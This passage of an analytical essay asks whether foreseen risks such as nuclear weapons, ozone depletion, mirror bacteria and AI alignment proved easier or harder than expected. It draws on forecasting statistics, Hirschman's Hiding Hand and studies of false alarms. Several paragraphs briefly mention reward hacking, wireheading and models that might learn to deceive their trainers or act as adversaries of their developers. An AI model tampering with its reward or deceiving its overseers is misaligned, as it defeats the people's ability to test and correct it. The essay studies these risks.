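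Optimists can cite OpenAI, which calls Astra "a significant step forward in model alignment", and Chen and colleagues, who think it may soon be practical to automate research on well-understood failures. Both claims come from organisations with an interest in good news, or from researchers they support. Pessimists can cite Bengio and colleagues on how hard it has become to test models before release, and OpenAI's warning about Astra, which is more credible because the company was criticising its own product.

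These claims are compatible. Developers have become better at correcting behaviour they can measure, while some of their measurements are becoming less reliable. The improvement probably matters more for everyday harms, but the loss of reliable measurement is more serious for an existential risk, because ordinary tests would miss the feared catastrophe. Neither trend has been tracked for long enough to tell which will prevail. OpenAI's comparison covers two successive models, and the automated repairs were mostly made to models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

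### What the work before 2016 contributed

The early work contributed few of the methods now in use. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' proposals for addressing sycophancy followed an approach published in 2023, and 95% of those for addressing power seeking trained the model to prefer better answers, mostly with another 2023 technique. These methods came from machine learning and required language models to work on, so a theorist in 2014 could hardly have developed them, as one would expect from Ord's idea of nearsightedness.

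Its concepts lasted longer. Amodei and colleagues credit MIRI with earlier work on *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward, and on the fact that any reward must exist in physical hardware that an agent could reach. The 2014 agenda included the problem of giving an agent a low impact on the world, and the 2016 list included much the same problem under the name "side effects". DeepMind's 2025 plan treats a model as a possible adversary of its developers, as Soares and Fallenstein did, although its practical defences come from computer security. Without the early writers, engineers would surely still have noticed reward hacking, because it was already spoiling their experiments. They might have been slower to ask whether a system could learn to deceive the people training it, because no system could do so in 2014.

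Several people connect the early work to later research agendas. Paul Christiano wrote a technical report for MIRI in 2014 and helped write the 2016 list. Two of that list's authors had already published informal essays on AI safety that inspired parts of it. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists. Shane Legg, whose measure of machine intelligence the 2014 agenda tried to improve on, helped write DeepMind's plan. The early field therefore kept some able researchers, but several of them might have taken up the subject anyway once AI systems became impressive.

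The largest effect of early research may have been the attention it drew to AI risk, which is also the hardest effect to value. The field was tiny when GiveWell looked at it in 2015, but within a decade the largest AI companies had safety teams and published plans. The same attention may also have done harm. People worried about AI risk helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, which Amodei now runs. Both companies do a great deal of safety research but also compete to build more capable systems. If early concern led to these systems being built sooner, it took away some of the time that early research was supposed to provide.

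Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting early because some errors come to light only with time, however expert the reviewers are. This reason does not depend on predicting the technology. A published proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs, stood unchallenged for years before somebody found the flaw. In twelve years of scrutiny, critics of the 2014 agenda have found that it misjudged how machines would come to understand human values, but its question of how to build a powerful agent with no reason to resist correction still has no accepted answer.

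## Do unforeseen problems prove easier or harder than expected?

Each of the six cases raises a hazard question, a solution question and a coordination question, for eighteen in all. In the table, a question counts as easier if people answered it, or reached agreement, with less trouble than they seem to have expected, even if the answer was unwelcome.

| Case | Hazard question | Solution question | Coordination question | Important problem missing from the first map |
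|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Easier: physicists settled it soon after the discovery of fission | Unsettled: no defence has removed the danger | Harder: one refusal defeated the plan for secrecy | What smoke from burning cities would do to the climate |
| Recombinant DNA | Easier: tests and experience soon reassured most biologists | Unsettled: disabled bacteria were hardier than biologists thought, but no real danger tested them | Easier: every laboratory observed the pause | Organisms that people release on purpose |
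| Ozone depletion | Harder: forecasts rose and fell for years and missed the hole | Easier: firms found substitutes once they had a market | Easier: governments signed before the cause of the hole was clear | Reactions on polar clouds |
| Nuclear winter | Harder: one question became five | Unsettled: nobody has had to feed the world through such a cooling | Unsettled: the research had no clear effect on arsenals | How sunlight lifts soot |
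| Mirror bacteria | Unsettled: nobody can safely run the direct test | Unsettled: researchers have tested drugs only indirectly | Easier so far: nobody sells mirror bacteria | Whether immune systems would detect an infection |
| AI alignment | Unsettled: experts still disagree about the danger | Unsettled: models learned about human values easily but became harder to test | Unsettled: companies study safety while competing | How to find out what a trained model has learned |

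Six questions proved easier than expected, three proved harder and nine remain unsettled. People tend to settle the easy questions first, so the two-to-one ratio is less encouraging than it looks. If six of the nine open questions turn out harder than expected and three easier, the totals will be equal, at nine each. These classifications are also rough, because ozone is the only case in which scientists published a series of numerical forecasts that others could later check. In the other cases, what people expected has to be inferred from letters, interviews and plans.

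The problems that the first researchers missed often belonged to a field they did not work in, such as immunology for mirror cells or climate science for nuclear war. Ozone depletion is a partial exception, because chemists knew about reactions on surfaces but had ignored them.

Several of the missing problems made the danger look worse. The pleasant surprises, such as circuit boards that needed no cleaning and AI models that wrote out their reasoning, came mostly from work on solutions. This contrast may be partly due to labeling, because researchers who find an overlooked fact that makes a danger milder usually call it an answer rather than a missing problem.

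Coordination was easiest where few people had to agree and they had little to lose by complying. Biologists gave up a few experiments for seven months, and the makers of CFCs could profit from the replacements. Szilárd, by contrast, asked rival physicists to delay the publications they needed to raise money.

An early forecast can also identify a danger but get its form wrong. AI Impacts cites H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs are small but burn indefinitely and leave old battlefields uninhabitable. Anyone who had planned for Wells's bombs would have prepared for long-lasting fires, but real atomic bombs do most of their damage at once.

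### Why most problems are easier than the average

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often things happen. She can't expect problems to prove harder or easier, on average, than she estimated. If she expected to learn next year that a problem was harder than she now thinks, she should raise her estimate of its difficulty today. Most problems may still prove easier than her average estimate.

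Suppose difficulty is log-uniform between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Then

median = √(10 × 10,000) ≈ 316

mean = (10,000 − 10) / ln(10,000/10) ≈ 1,446

share of problems easier than the mean = ln(1,446/10) / ln(10,000/10) ≈ 72%

The mean is more than four times the median because a few problems are very hard. The 72% of problems below the mean take about 289 researcher-years on average, and the 28% above it take about 4,424. A funder who budgets 1,446 researcher-years for each problem will usually have some left over, but will need all of the surplus for the problems that exceed the budget.

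After 100 researcher-years, the forecaster is twice as likely to have had bad news as good, even though her first estimate was unbiased. There is a one-in-three chance that the problem will be solved by then, in which case its average difficulty is only 39 researcher-years. Otherwise, her mean estimate rises to about 2,150. Weighting the two results by their chances gives 1,446, the same as her first estimate.

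People who study a hard problem for decades should therefore expect to raise their estimates of its difficulty along the way, even if their first forecast was sound. The scientists still arguing about soot from city fires are an example. Historians who look only at solved problems will instead get the impression that problems prove easier than expected. If every problem received 1,000 researcher-years of work and then lost its funding, two-thirds would be solved, after an average of about 215 researcher-years, and all of those would have taken less work than the mean forecast of 1,446.

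"Easier than expected" also depends on what people mean by "expected". A forecaster who compares results with her median will find half of the problems easier and half harder. Few scientists who give a single figure say whether it is a median, a mean or the outcome they find easiest to picture.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a problem could be useful, an idea he called the Hiding Hand. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019), he describes people who take on a task because it looks manageable, find it harder than they expected, and then have to solve the difficulties because they can no longer back out. On his account, they also underestimate their own ingenuity, so they often cope better than a realistic planner would have predicted.

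Hirschman based his Hiding Hand principle on eleven development projects. One was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to pulp local bamboo. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins recount in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* that 85% of the bamboo died when the mill began operating, and that its managers found other raw materials. The planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the loss of the bamboo. But the mill later failed badly, so it is weak support for the principle.

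Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) tested Hirschman's claim on data from 2,062 infrastructure projects, though only 327 had figures for both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg reasoned that if Hirschman was right, projects should typically exceed their forecast benefits by more than they exceed their forecast costs. On average, planners underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. Rail projects cost 40% more and carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast.

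About a fifth of projects fitted Hirschman's description. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had 90% more traffic. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the much more common combination of high costs and disappointing benefits the "Malevolent Hiding Hand", as Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins explain.

Three scholars replied. Lepenies (2018) objected to judging qualitative work by statistics from a large sample. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, wanted to count a project's wider effects on development. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, examined 161 projects funded by the World Bank and found that Hirschman's pattern was the more common.

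In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg answered that wider effects, when they exist at all, typically add only 10% to 20% to a project's benefits. Adding 20% to the average rail project's benefits would still leave them at about 79% of the forecast. He also criticised Ika's data, for which project supervisors recalled a project and rated it on a seven-point scale. Ika counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so supervisors who answered at random would have reported success 57% of the time. Both objections are fair, and supervisors probably also remember projects as more successful than they were.

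Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins avoided this weakness by comparing the estimated and actual economic results of 43 hydropower dams. Hirschman's pattern appeared in 33% of them and the malevolent one in 21%. The projects that fitted Hirschman's pattern gained about $11.3 billion, while the others lost about $2.3 billion. This is the best evidence for Hirschman's view, but the difference between 33% and 21% is only five dams. The sample also contains only completed dams with full records, so it excludes any that were abandoned because of their problems.

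The two sides also measure success differently. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that Flyvbjerg's data cover construction costs and first-year use, which aren't enough to tell whether a project was worth building. Suppose planners expect a railway to return $3 of benefits for each dollar spent. If it costs 40% more and attracts 34% fewer passengers than forecast, it still returns about $1.41 per dollar, so it was worth building despite the poor forecast.

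Flyvbjerg has better evidence than Hirschman on the narrower question of whether unforeseen ingenuity usually makes up for unforeseen difficulty, but that evidence may not apply well to research on new risks. Dam builders are committed once they start, because a half-finished dam is nearly useless, whereas a scientist can drop an unpromising line of work and publish what she has learned. The closest parallel among the six cases is the phase-out of CFCs, in which firms bound by a treaty found cheaper methods than they had expected. Ignorance of the difficulties did not lead them to start, so the case supports Hirschman's faith in ingenuity but not his argument for ignorance.

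### What regulation was expected to cost

Forecasts of the cost of regulation tend to be too high. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predictions with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predicted total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

This is weaker evidence of pessimism than it seems. If errors in each direction were equally likely, at least 12 of 18 estimates would still be too high about one time in eight. An unbiased forecaster would also overestimate more often than not if a few rules were extremely expensive, because most rules would then cost less than the mean, just as most problems are easier than the mean. Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost makes the distortion worse. In the log-uniform example, someone who always predicted the correct mean of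 1,446 would have an average ratio of about 21. Regulatory costs vary far less, but the same bias affects any such average.

Harrington and colleagues also found that many estimates of total cost were too high because the rules reduced pollution by less than regulators had predicted. If a rule costs half as much because firms cut half as much pollution, the lower cost doesn't show that the problem was easy. Cheaper technology is better evidence of that, and it contributed to some of the savings.

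Forecasters' interests may explain part of the difference between railways and regulations. A railway's promoters want it approved, so they have reason to predict low costs. Firms facing a new rule have reason to predict high costs, and regulators often rely on those firms for information. A scientist applying for a grant to study a new risk may likewise be tempted to describe the danger as large and the solution as within reach, so a funder should look for estimates from people who would gain nothing from the grant.

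### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are a test case that involves no factories or treaties. A constant 1% chance of proof each year roughly fitted Hisano and Sornette's list of conjectures. That rate implies a median wait of 69 years, well below the average of 100, and mathematicians would settle about 63% of conjectures in less than the average time.

Anyone who looked only at settled conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures take to settle. Of the conjectures that mathematicians proposed exactly 50 years ago, about 39% would now be settled, after an average of 23 years. The average wait for all of them, including those still open, would be more than four times as long.

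At a constant rate of success, the expected remaining wait is still a century after 50 years of failure. In the log-uniform model, the expected remaining effort rises from 1,446 researcher-years at the start to about 2,050 after 100 researcher-years without success. The list of conjectures can't show whether mathematicians were surprised, because nobody recorded how long they expected each proof to take. It also gives waiting times rather than hours of work, and some conjectures may have stayed open simply because few people tried to prove them.

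### How often alarms prove false

Some suspected dangers turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collects 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation. It counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk was absent.

Four of the 88 cases passed. In about a third, evidence showed that the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, which critics had dismissed, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In roughly another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation and precautions that would have created risks of their own.

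The four false alarms were an expected return of a corn disease in 1971, a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, and restrictions on irradiated food. In the swine flu case, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Three theories about the timing of epidemics all pointed to an outbreak the following season. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines, and about 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

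One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials who considered the idea feared that distribution would then take too long. Their concern was reasonable, but the suggestion was too, because storing the vaccine would have kept the option to vaccinate while sparing people the injections if the danger was not real.

Four out of 88 does not mean that only 5% of alarms are false, because Hansen and Tickner began with alleged mistakes rather than a complete list of warnings. Their definition also excludes the false claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, because governments did not restrict the vaccine. But that claim frightened many parents into refusing the vaccine, and it belongs in any estimate of how likely a suspected hazard is to be real.

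Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm suits regulators better than funders of early research, because it doesn't count a decision to study a risk as regulation. A study that finds no serious danger therefore can't be a false alarm, and it usually costs much less than a mistaken ban or a national vaccination programme. They note that all four alarms led to new research. The swine flu programme, for example, improved doctors' understanding of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Such benefits don't show that the precautions were worth their cost, since the same money might have funded better research.

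### Garfinkel on the risks that stay worrying

Ben Garfinkel's *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives a general reason to expect reassurance. He suggests that dangers that at first seem like they might well threaten human survival should each be given about a 10% chance of being a major risk. If people could then learn the truth, they would have a 90% chance of becoming less worried and a 10% chance of becoming far more worried. The average probability across these outcomes is still 10%, so reassurance is likely even if first impressions are unbiased.

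Some dangers are much easier to study than others. Garfinkel compares two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays out. A player can look up the first machine's model number, but the second has no markings. She will probably learn that the first never pays, and will then have more hope for the second than for the first, even though she has learned nothing about the second. In the same way, people will usually end up most worried about the dangers they understand least.

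Garfinkel's example of a fear that later eased is overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought might soon threaten human survival. He thinks someone new to the issue at the time could reasonably have given the idea a 10% chance. He notes that scientists studying climate change have tested models and records of past temperatures, while people worried about misaligned AI rely heavily on analogies and ambiguous concepts. He still thinks people may be right to give AI the most attention if the danger might be very large and nobody can rule it out, even if they will probably look too worried in hindsight.

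Readers questioned the starting figure. One thought that, on reflection, about 99 in 100 alarming ideas would seem only 1% likely and the last would seem certain. The starting chance should then be about 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or roughly 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the most plausible dangers, and that a chance below 1% is reasonable for most others, such as the collapse of honeybee populations. Another reader thought that any technology more powerful than people might deserve a starting chance of 50%. Someone who starts at 50% should expect further thought to be alarming as often as it is reassuring.

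The six cases give the argument mixed support. Concern fell after physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the air and after biologists tested recombinant DNA. Nuclear winter and AI alignment are hard to test and are still worrying. But the discovery of fission confirmed Szilárd's fear, and research eventually showed that ozone loss was larger than the models had predicted.

The ozone forecasts also show how people can mistake an improved model for a complete one. Predicted ozone losses fell between 1979 and 1984, which looked like the reassurance Garfinkel describes, but the models still left out the chemical reaction that mattered most over Antarctica. Falling concern is therefore more trustworthy when researchers have measured the outcome itself.

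Of these cases, mirror bacteria fit least well. Several experts were sceptical at first, probably with estimates far below 10%, and grew more worried as they checked the argument. They checked it mostly by reasoning, because nobody could test a whole mirror cell. Garfinkel's claim about which risks stay worrying therefore fits these cases better than his claim that study usually reassures. Six famous cases are a poor test of the second claim, though, because people soon forget a danger that a few weeks of study shows to be unfounded.

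### Who can compile the record

A list of past existential risks cannot include one that ended in extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. The absence of such a case from the table is therefore no evidence that the risks were small. Lesser disasters are more informative because they leave survivors. If dangerous technologies often killed a tenth of humanity and occasionally everyone, people would probably have seen some of the smaller catastrophes. Not having seen any is weaker evidence about a danger such as a self-spreading fire in the atmosphere, which would have few small versions.

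The historical record also favours famous cases. When AI Impacts looked for past efforts comparable to work on AI risk, all four examples it described concerned nuclear weapons, and three of them involved Szilárd. Historians remember warnings that led to a bomb, a treaty or a public quarrel. They are less likely to record a chemist who noticed a hazard, changed the recipe and told nobody outside the firm, or a biologist whose fear proved groundless within a month. The record therefore leaves out some problems that were easy to resolve. It may also leave out hard ones, such as a question that a small group failed to answer before its money ran out.

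Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Suppose scientists warn of ten dangers, five of which are real, and people prevent four of those five. An observer who sees only one disaster may conclude that only one of the ten warnings was justified, when in fact five were. Similarly, if nobody ever makes mirror bacteria, people will always be able to doubt that they were dangerous. There is much less room for doubt about ozone depletion because the ozone hole appeared before the treaty could have much effect.

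When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people can also take credit for preventing a danger that never existed. Supporters of the swine flu programme can't easily do this, because only about a fifth of Americans received the vaccine and the epidemic still did not come. If nearly everyone had received it, supporters could have cited the absence of an epidemic as proof that the programme worked.
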